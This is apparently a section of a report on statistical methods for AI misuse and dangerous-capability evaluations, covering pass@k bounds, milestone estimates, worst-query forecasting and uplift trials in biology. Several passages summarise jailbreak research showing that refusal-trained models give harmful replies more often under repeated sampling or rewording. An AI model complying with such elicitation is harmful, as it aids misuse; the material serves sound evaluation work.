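Some evaluators may run a task until it succeeds and then stop, since one success shows that the model can do it. On average, the success rate from such a series overestimates the true rate. If the first success comes on run N, the observed rate is 1/N, and an early lucky success makes it very high. If the true success rate p is 2%, the average of 1/N is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), or about 8%, four times the true rate.

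The average number of runs up to the first success is still 1/p, so the cost of the whole series is an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of the expected cost per success. An evaluator who wants an unbiased success rate can instead stop at the fifth success and divide four by N − 1, where N is now the total number of runs, including the fifth success.

The stopping rule also changes the exact interval. If Irregular had stopped its network challenge at a first success on run 24, the upper end for p would be 15% instead of 21%, and the lower end of the cost interval would be about $270 instead of $190. A Bayesian interval would stay the same, because the relative likelihoods of different values of p are the same under both rules. Without a record of the stopping rule, a reader can't tell which exact interval applies.

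Planning to stop at the first success or after n runs, whichever comes first, does not change the bound for zero successes, because that result still requires all n runs to fail.

### Estimating p from milestones or expert help

If a task almost never succeeds, an evaluator can learn more by testing its parts. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, proposed two ways to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In the milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into steps and starts the agent at each one with the earlier steps already complete. Multiplying the success rates gives the estimate for the whole task:

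p = P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × P(step 3 after step 2) × …

If three steps each succeed 10% of the time, the success rate p for the whole task is 0.1%. With 300 runs of the whole task, there would be a 74% chance that every run fails, and the standard error of the estimate would be 1.8 times p. Using 100 runs to test each step separately would reduce the standard error to about half of p, because about ten runs would succeed at each step.

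The other method measures how much expert help the model needs. At each turn, the model writes several possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gave them. An expert then chooses the first one that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

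Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes do, so they could compare the estimates with actual success rates. They made a hundred runs of each whole task and a hundred at each milestone. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each turn. These are half of the tasks:

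| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate | Actual rate, every milestone in order | Actual rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 36% | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 39% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 95% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |

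The milestone estimates were good when a run had to pass every milestone in order, with only one of the ten actual success rates falling outside its interval. But when only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, because agents also reached the answer by routes that skipped or missed a milestone. The final result usually matters most in a misuse evaluation. On the task of modifying a program twice, the milestone estimate implies a 10% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, while the actual success rate of 3% implies a 95% chance.

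In *Imaging-101* (2026), a newer example from scientific image processing, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 3 of the 22 tasks for which both its plan and its separate pieces of code had been marked wrong. Multiplying the results for the parts would have given those tasks a success rate of zero. Multiplication works better when there is only one route and every step has a known answer, but few harmful projects are that regular. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used multiplication on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and found that the error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle grew.

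The expert-help estimates were much worse and had little relation to the actual rates. The formula halves the estimate at each milestone even when the model's first choice is right and almost any other choice would also have worked. The doubling task has eight milestones, so a model whose first choice is right every time gets an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%, on a task that GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion formula can fix the estimates, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same help score as a hard one.

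Expert help is still worth measuring if the evaluator reports success rates with and without it instead of converting the help into a probability. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, giving the agent a verified route through each case raised Gemini Flash's success rate from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%. A similar result on a harmful task would mean that the model mainly lacked a plan, so an actor who already had one would be much more dangerous than a novice.

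Milestones can also show why a model fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to reach the stage where it would have needed information from earlier in the task, which made it seem poor at reusing that information.

### When every milestone fails

In one of the DeepMind tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each made ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. Both models failed all forty of their runs. The researchers' Bayesian upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task in one try was below 1 in 2,700.

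In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what those failures imply about an actor who keeps trying, which depends on whether a failure wipes out earlier progress. They counted each try at a single milestone as one step attempt, then calculated the most step attempts the actor could make while the evaluator could still say, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing was at most 1%. The limit is 185 if every failure sends the actor back to the start, and 10 if the actor keeps the milestones already passed.

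For example, suppose the success rate is the same at all four milestones and is 8.8%, the highest value that forty failures leave plausible at 97.5% confidence. An actor who has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, so a hundred attempts at individual milestones give at most a 0.6% chance of finishing. If the actor keeps each success, any four successes in those hundred attempts are enough, and the chance is 98%. Someone who keeps their access to a network after the next step fails, or who can store a finished intermediate product, is closer to the second case.

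The bounds are this tight only because they assume that all four milestones are necessary and that success at one doesn't make success at the others more likely. After forty failed runs of the whole task, a p of up to 8.8% would still be plausible, whereas multiplying four milestone bounds of 8.8% gives 0.006%. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds an approach that makes every milestone work, and in the rest all of them fail. Multiplying the four 5% success rates gives 1 in 160,000, but the true chance of finishing is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that milestone runs alone don't test such assumptions.

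### Choosing the number of runs

An evaluator should decide before starting which pass@k would be too high for the actor in question. If that limit is q, the number of failed runs needed to exclude anything higher with 95% confidence is

n = k × ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)

| Highest acceptable pass@k (q) | Runs for 10 attempts | Runs for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,981 | 29,807 |
| 5% | 584 | 5,840 |
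| 10% | 284 | 2,843 |
| 20% | 134 | 1,343 |
| 50% | 43 | 432 |

At Irregular's average costs per run, 5,840 runs would cost about $22,000 for the cryptographic challenge and $235,000 for the network challenge. An evaluator who can afford only a hundred runs knows in advance that even zero successes would leave a pass@10 of up to 26% plausible. If that result would be too weak to support a decision, it is better to change the test than to run it and report zero successes as reassurance.

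Milestones can reduce the number of runs needed if the assumptions behind them are believable. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures it takes to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing a four-step task within a million step attempts is at most 0.01%. It takes about 1,200 if every failure wipes out progress and about 16 million if progress survives. They also prove that, when the chance of finishing is very small, the most efficient plan divides the runs equally among the milestones that remain hard for the actor and assigns almost none to those the actor would nearly always pass.

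A plan that requires zero successes will often fail to clear a model that is below the limit. Suppose the limit for pass@10 is 5% and the true value is 1%. In 584 runs, there is a 44% chance of at least one success, and the evaluator could then not exclude 5%. A plan that allows one success needs about 925 runs, but it reduces the chance of failing to exclude 5% to 24%. The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance, because allowing a success only after seeing one would reduce the true confidence below 95%.

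Testing several tasks also takes more runs per task. With twenty separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all twenty at once, the evaluator can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which doubles the number of runs needed for each task.

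## Predicting success at attempt numbers that were not run

A test with 50 runs per task can estimate pass@50 directly but not pass@1000, because the unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs. Some actors can make a thousand attempts, and people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at that scale.

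In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them and used an AI judge to decide which replies were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. The rate rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4.

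For a single task, extrapolating is simple but imprecise. The evaluator puts the estimate of p, the success rate per attempt, into the pass@k formula, and uncertainty about p carries over to the prediction. If one run in 100 succeeded, the 95% interval for p is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so pass@1000 could be anywhere from 22% to nearly 100%. For a set of tasks, the evaluator also needs to know how p varies between them, especially among the hardest tasks.

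### Why the average rises slowly

Brown and colleagues (2024) sampled language models up to 10,000 times on each of a set of mathematics problems and found that average pass@k rose in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the pattern as a power law:

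−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Once the model has solved most tasks, the left side is close to the share it has not yet solved. That share falls by the same factor each time k grows tenfold. If b is 0.3, it halves.

This is surprising because failures on a single task disappear much faster. If p is 10%, the chance that every attempt fails is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and found that this chance shrank exponentially for each one, as the pass@k formula predicts.

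The average shrinks slowly because tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the tasks without a success are mostly those with a p below about 1/k, so the average depends increasingly on the hardest tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that failures follow a power law with exponent b if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. With b at 0.3, about half as many tasks have a p below 0.01% as below 0.1%, and about a quarter as many have a p below 0.001%.

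For one model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the number of samples allowed, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

The power law's exponent therefore depends on the tasks chosen as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in benchmarks partly because benchmark creators deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty. An evaluator with ten tasks chosen by biosecurity experts has no reason to expect the exponent found on mathematics problems. On any one of those ten tasks, the chance that every attempt fails would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts.

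### Problems with fitting a straight line

The easiest way to extrapolate is to estimate average pass@k for every k up to the number of runs, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that this breaks the assumptions of ordinary line-fitting. The points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent. If a task has had both successes and failures, its estimate at one value of k determines its estimates at all the others. The points also differ in precision, but the fit weights them equally.

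The true curve may not be a power law, or may follow one only at values of k far larger than any that were run. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.1. The first term dominates at first, but it shrinks faster than the second, which dominates once k is large. The failure rate is 52% after one attempt and 6.6% after ten. A power law fitted to those two points predicts a failure rate of 0.1% after a thousand attempts, but the actual rate is 1.1%, about ten times as high.

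In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, line-fitting often predicted success rates above 100%. This may be partly because they fitted a formula in which pass@k itself is a power of k and so can grow without limit. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues describe can't exceed 100%, so the comparison may make line-fitting look worse than it is. The objections about independence and small k apply to both formulas.

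### The beta-binomial method

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many tasks have a p very close to zero, and for large k the failure rate shrinks as k^(−α).

If a task's p comes from this distribution, the probability of c successes in n runs is

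P(c) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c runs from n, and B is the beta function, which any statistics program can compute. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator calculates P(c) for every task from its observed successes, multiplies the results together and finds the α and β that make the product largest. These two values give the prediction:

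pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Under the formula, if the first j attempts at a task all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance falls with each failure because each one makes it more likely that the task is hard, even though the task's own p never changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a distribution, but they first sorted tasks into bins by observed success rate, partly to handle tasks with no successes. Kazdan and colleagues found that this binning gave too much weight to very hard tasks and made predictions too low at large k. The beta-binomial formula uses the counts directly, so tasks with no successes need no special treatment.

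Suppose the fit gives an α of 0.4 and a β of 4. The average success rate per attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k when p follows Beta(0.4, 4) | Pass@k if every task had a p of 9.1% | Chance of success on the next attempt after k failures, Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | practically 100% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% | 0.04% |
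| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% | 0.004% |

After a hundred attempts per task, about a quarter of the tasks would still have no successes, whereas an evaluator who used the average p would expect at least one success on almost every task. Going from a hundred attempts to a thousand would raise the share of tasks with at least one success by only 16 percentage points.

The prediction depends heavily on α, which is hard to estimate. Beta(0.3, 3) and Beta(0.5, 5) have the same mean of 9.1%, but their pass@1000 values are 83% and 93%, so the first leaves more than twice as many tasks unsolved. With 20 runs per task, the expected share of tasks without a success is 53% for the first and 44% for the second. In a test with 50 tasks, that share has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evaluator could easily mistake one distribution for the other. The evaluator should resample the tasks with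 replacement, repeat the fit each time and report the range of predictions.

### Spending more runs on hard tasks

A task with a p of 25% and one with a p of 75% will both almost certainly succeed within a thousand attempts, so the difference between them doesn't affect pass@1000. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest runs. They calculate that the tasks most worth running have a p of around 1/(2k), or 0.05% when k is 1,000. Allocating runs this way gives tasks unequal numbers of runs, so it works with the beta-binomial fit but not with line-fitting, which needs the same number for every task.

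They tried this on 64 simulated tasks with 256 runs in total, an average of four per task. The typical error in predicted pass@1000 was 0.4 percentage points when they divided the runs equally and 0.2 when they gave hard tasks more runs. Schaeffer and colleagues' method had typical errors of 17 and 5 points respectively. However, the simulation suited the beta-binomial method because its success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which is a beta distribution, as the method assumes.

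On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the extra sampling from that of the better fit. Most tasks in many misuse evaluations are hard, and Kazdan and colleagues report that the extra sampling helps little in that situation because there are few easy tasks to take runs from.

### How accurate the predictions were

Kazdan and colleagues ran their main test on published data from sets of programming contest problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each set had 100 to 200 tasks, with 10,000 real samples per task. The researchers gave each method 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per task, and compared its predictions with the success rates in the full data for k up to 1,000. The beta-binomial predictions were the closest across models and task sets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the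 other methods, so a typical error was less than a third as large.

Singh and Singh tested beta-binomial predictions on some of the same data, using the success counts to be expected from 64 runs per task and leaving out random error:

| Task set and model | Pass@1000 from 10,000 samples per task | Beta-binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 97.0% | 95.7% |
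| School mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 31.9% | 27.7% |

The errors are small in percentage points, at most 4.2. But on school mathematics the method predicted that one task in 100,000 would remain unsolved, when the true figure was about one in 500. The cause was a single problem out of 127, which had a p of 0.13%. Every other problem had a p above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted to those implied that almost no problem would be so hard. A misuse evaluator has to worry about the opposite case, in which a model almost never succeeds at any task but one. An average could hide that task too, so the evaluator should look at each task's results before fitting a curve.

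Assuming an unlimited number of tasks, Singh and Singh also calculated how far pass@1000 could vary without changing the success counts. With 16 runs per task, Llama-3-70B's pass@1000 could be anywhere from 92.4% to 99.997% on competition mathematics and from 22% to 50% on programming contests. With 64 runs, each range shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point or less. How quickly the range shrinks depends on the exact spread of difficulty across tasks, so 64 runs may not be enough for other sets of tasks.

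An evaluator can get a rougher range with almost no calculation. If z is the share of tasks expected to have no success in n runs, Singh and Singh show that for any larger k

1 − z ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − z^(k/n)

Pass@k is at the lower end of the range if every task without a success is impossible, and at the upper end if all tasks have the same success probability p. For Beta(0.4, 4) and 20 runs, the expected share of tasks without a success, z, is 48%, so pass@100 must be between 52% and 98%. The beta-binomial prediction of 74% is more precise only because it assumes that p follows a beta distribution across tasks. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, ranges like this one and model-based predictions separately.

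Evaluators can also test the prediction method on runs that weren't used to fit it. With 100 runs per task, they can fit the distribution to the first 20, predict pass@100 and compare the result with the direct estimate from all 100. A method that fails this test shouldn't be used to predict pass@1000, though passing doesn't guarantee accurate predictions at higher attempt numbers.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

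Pass@k concerns repeated attempts at the same task. A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst query will be among the thousands or millions of different ones that people send a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict this from a much smaller test.

They start with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.01% and look harmless in every ordinary test. The probabilities therefore contain information that a list of passes and failures does not. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

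score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities near zero that would otherwise be hard to tell apart. A p of 0.01% has a score of −2.2, 1% has −1.5, and 50% has 0.4.

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. They fit a line to the ten points, extend it to a share of one in n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is their forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

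For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, or 10^(−4), and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, or 10^(−3). A straight line then means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.69), or 2%. Small errors in the highest scores change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 figure had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6% instead of 2%.

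The same line also gives a forecast for an actor who sends many different queries once each. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries. This chance can be high even if no single query is very effective. If 100,000 queries have an average elicitation probability of 0.001%, the actor has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

### How often the forecasts were right

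Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 model-written misuse queries for each of 19 topics. They used tests of up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Even if the better 72% of forecasts were all off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so an error that large might not change a decision, but an evaluator shouldn't treat a factor of ten as the maximum error.

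The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model without enough safeguards.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed target output, which takes much less compute than drawing thousands of replies. An actor would accept any useful reply, so a developer would need to forecast the probability of getting any useful reply, which is usually higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each query and checked them for useful information. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

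Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much worse results on real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic from a public collection of conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

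Their analysis helps explain why the two studies disagree. Random error in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. But the forecast will be too low if the highest scores curve away from the line, or if the test is missing a rare and especially dangerous kind of query. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each topic from a single set of instructions, so the queries were probably much more alike than real users' messages. An evaluator therefore can't assume that this method's errors will overstate the risk.

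Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could try this before release, but it doesn't help an outside evaluator who has to assess a model as it is.

### Making rare outcomes common

Sometimes an evaluator can avoid extrapolating by estimating a very small p directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, draw replies from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

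estimated p = average of (probability under the original / probability under the copy), counting harmless replies as zero

If 10% of the copy's replies are harmful and the original is a thousand times less likely to produce each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.01%. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 replies.

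The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to study rare behaviour using only the model's inputs and outputs. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies. In long agent runs, the difference between the copy and the original would build up over thousands of tokens and make the correction much less stable. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

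### What breaks a forecast

A beta distribution gives no weight to impossible tasks, where p is exactly zero, so predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the tasks had a p of 30% and half were impossible. The true pass@k levels off at 50%, but the prediction was too high when they divided the runs equally among tasks, because the method couldn't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Extra runs on the tasks without successes quickly corrected this.

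Kazdan and colleagues also tried adding a share of impossible tasks to the model. If 10% of tasks were impossible and the rest followed Beta(0.4, 4), pass@1000 would be 80% instead of 89%. This matters for task sets such as ExploitGym, where an attacker probably can't use 30–40% of the flaws to run code.

Zeros cause a different problem for the forecast of the worst query, because a query with no harmful replies in the sample has an estimated p of zero and therefore no finite score. When fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful reply, Jones and colleagues drew 500 replies per query instead of 100. If fewer than ten queries have produced one even then, the evaluator has too few points to fit the line.

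**Different queries or tasks.** Both methods assume that the test resembles what the model will face later. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion real ones would contain about a hundred. If nothing in the test resembles those prompts, an evaluator can't detect them from the test's highest scores. Sampling from recent real use and forecasting separately for different kinds of query can reduce this risk. But people may start using a model in new ways because it has become more capable.

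Neither method covers actors who learn from failures or adjust their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If an actor finds a wording that raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts rises from 1% to 63%. A forecast based on fixed queries will usually be too low for such actors.

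**False positives.** A check that is accurate enough for ten runs may be too inaccurate for forecasting ten thousand. If it wrongly passes one failure in 10,000, an impossible task has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 10,000 runs. The predicted pass@k of every task also approaches 100% as k grows, because the formula treats a small error rate the same as a small success probability p.

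Llama-3.1-8B was found to give a harmful reply to 74% of requests within 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful could in principle produce most of the increase seen with repeated sampling, although such mistakes would probably cluster on certain requests and so affect fewer of them. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need to test it on about 30,000 replies known to be harmless and find no mistakes. It is usually less work to read the replies that the judge marked as harmful, starting with requests that have only one or two such replies.

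## Measuring uplift against a baseline

A high pass@k with an AI system doesn't by itself mean high uplift, because an actor without the system can retry too. Let p₀ be the actor's success rate per attempt at the baseline and p₁ the rate with the system. If both rates are fixed and attempts are independent, the uplift at k attempts is the difference between the two values of pass@k:

gap = (1 − p₀)^k − (1 − p₁)^k

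Suppose the system raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 3%.

| Attempts (k) | Baseline pass@k | Pass@k with AI | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 17 | 2.7 |
| 54 | 42% | 81% | 39 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 32 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 95% | practically 100% | 5 | 1.05 |

The same system therefore adds 2, 39 or 5 percentage points to the chance of success, depending on how often the actor can try. The increase is small at the extremes because, with or without the system, an actor will probably fail in a few attempts and probably succeed in a great many.

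To find the peak, consider what one more attempt adds after k attempts. It matters only if the first k all failed and the next one succeeds, which has probability p₁(1 − p₁)^k with the system and p₀(1 − p₀)^k without it. The gap keeps growing as long as the first of these is larger, which means as long as

k < ln(p₁/p₀) / ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]

Here the right side is 53.8, so the 54th attempt is the last one that widens the gap.

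When both success rates are small, the peak gap depends almost entirely on their ratio. Doubling the success rate adds at most about 25 percentage points, tripling it 38 or 39, and multiplying it by ten about 70. The rates themselves determine how many attempts it takes to reach the peak. For example, a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% reaches its peak gap of about 38 points only after some 5,500 attempts.

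### Gap, ratio, or attempts saved

The gap is the right figure for an actor who runs one campaign with a known number of attempts. It also converts easily into a number of people. If a hundred such actors make ten attempts each, about 17 more of them succeed with the system in the table than at baseline.

The ratio at k = 1 is better for mass fraud, where every success does harm, because AI multiplies the expected number of victims per message by that ratio. The ratio is a poor summary on its own, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.003% is also a tripling, but an actor with ten attempts would still almost certainly fail.

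If an actor can keep trying until something works, the gap in success probability eventually vanishes and the ratio approaches 1, but the system still saves a lot of effort. The expected number of attempts per success is 100 without it and 33 with it, whatever the value of k. At one attempt a week, the expected time to a success falls from nearly two years to less than eight months. At $500 an attempt, the cost per success falls from $50,000 to about $16,700.

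A related figure is the number of unaided attempts that give the same chance of success as one aided attempt. This is ln(1 − p₁)/ln(1 − p₀), or 3.03 in the example, and it is the same for every k. Ten attempts with the system are therefore equivalent to about thirty without it.

All of these comparisons give both actors the same k, which isn't always fair. Suppose the system leaves the success rate per attempt at 1% but lets the actor make 40 attempts a year instead of 10. The chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 33%, but a comparison at equal k would show no uplift. Evaluators should compare what the two actors can do with the same time and money, and let the number of attempts differ.

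### Choosing the baseline

Most biology trials compare an AI system with the internet alone. Anthropic defends this choice by arguing that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative, which was clearly true when chatbots were new. Today an actor who can't use the system being tested can usually use another, including open models that nobody can withdraw, so an internet-only group now represents few actors. The comparison still measures how much AI has added in total, but it no longer isolates how much releasing one more model would add.

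Comparing a new model with an earlier one isolates what the new model adds, but it can hide a gradual rise in the chance of success. If each release makes success 1.3 times as likely as the last, no single comparison shows a dramatic increase, yet five releases together multiply the chance by about 3.7. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline.

Anthropic used both an internet-only baseline and a previous-model baseline in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and graders counted critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The average was 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. In an earlier trial, a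 group using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. That group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with about ten people per group, its better result than the Opus 4.6 group's could also be due to chance. If Anthropic had used only the previous model as its baseline, it would have compared Mythos Preview with an unusually weak result.

A third possible baseline is a paid expert. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success per attempt alone, 4% with an AI system and 5% with a hired specialist. Over ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are 10%, 34% and 40%. The novice's chance with the system is about 24 points higher than alone and about 7 points lower than with the specialist. But few specialists would knowingly help with a weapon, and some would report the request. If the novice has only a 10% chance of finding a willing one, the baseline falls to about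 13%, and most of the uplift remains. Paid help is a more realistic baseline for an intruder who can buy a working exploit, and the uplift may then be mainly the money saved.

Developers' rules differ on whether to use a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability levels at which three large developers promise stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Google DeepMind defines its level by the harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI defines its two levels by what the model can do and names no baseline. A model could therefore reach one of OpenAI's levels without reaching Google DeepMind's, even if both companies had the same test results. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber level.

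Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit, expected harm per year, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Uplift is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose 100 people a year each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, and an AI system raises this to 200 people with a 3% chance each. The expected number of successes rises from one to six. Of the five extra successes, two come from the original 100 people having better odds, one from another 100 people trying at the old odds, and two from those additional people having better odds as well. An evaluation that measured only the success rate would capture only the first two.

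The baseline also needs enough runs or participants of its own. Three successes in 100 runs with a model and none in 100 without it do not prove uplift, because if the model made no difference, all three successes would still fall on its side 12% of the time. The ratio of the two success rates is also undefined when the baseline has no successes, so the evaluator should report the difference between the rates with an uncertainty interval.

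### Trials with human participants

A human uplift trial measures success per person. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. Each participant may make many attempts, and the result already includes those retries, so when evaluators put the trial's success rate into the pass@k formula, k should be the number of independent actors. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds rises from 40% to 65%.

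*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein.

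The control group of 76 could use the internet, but Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 participants also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

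The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

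Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

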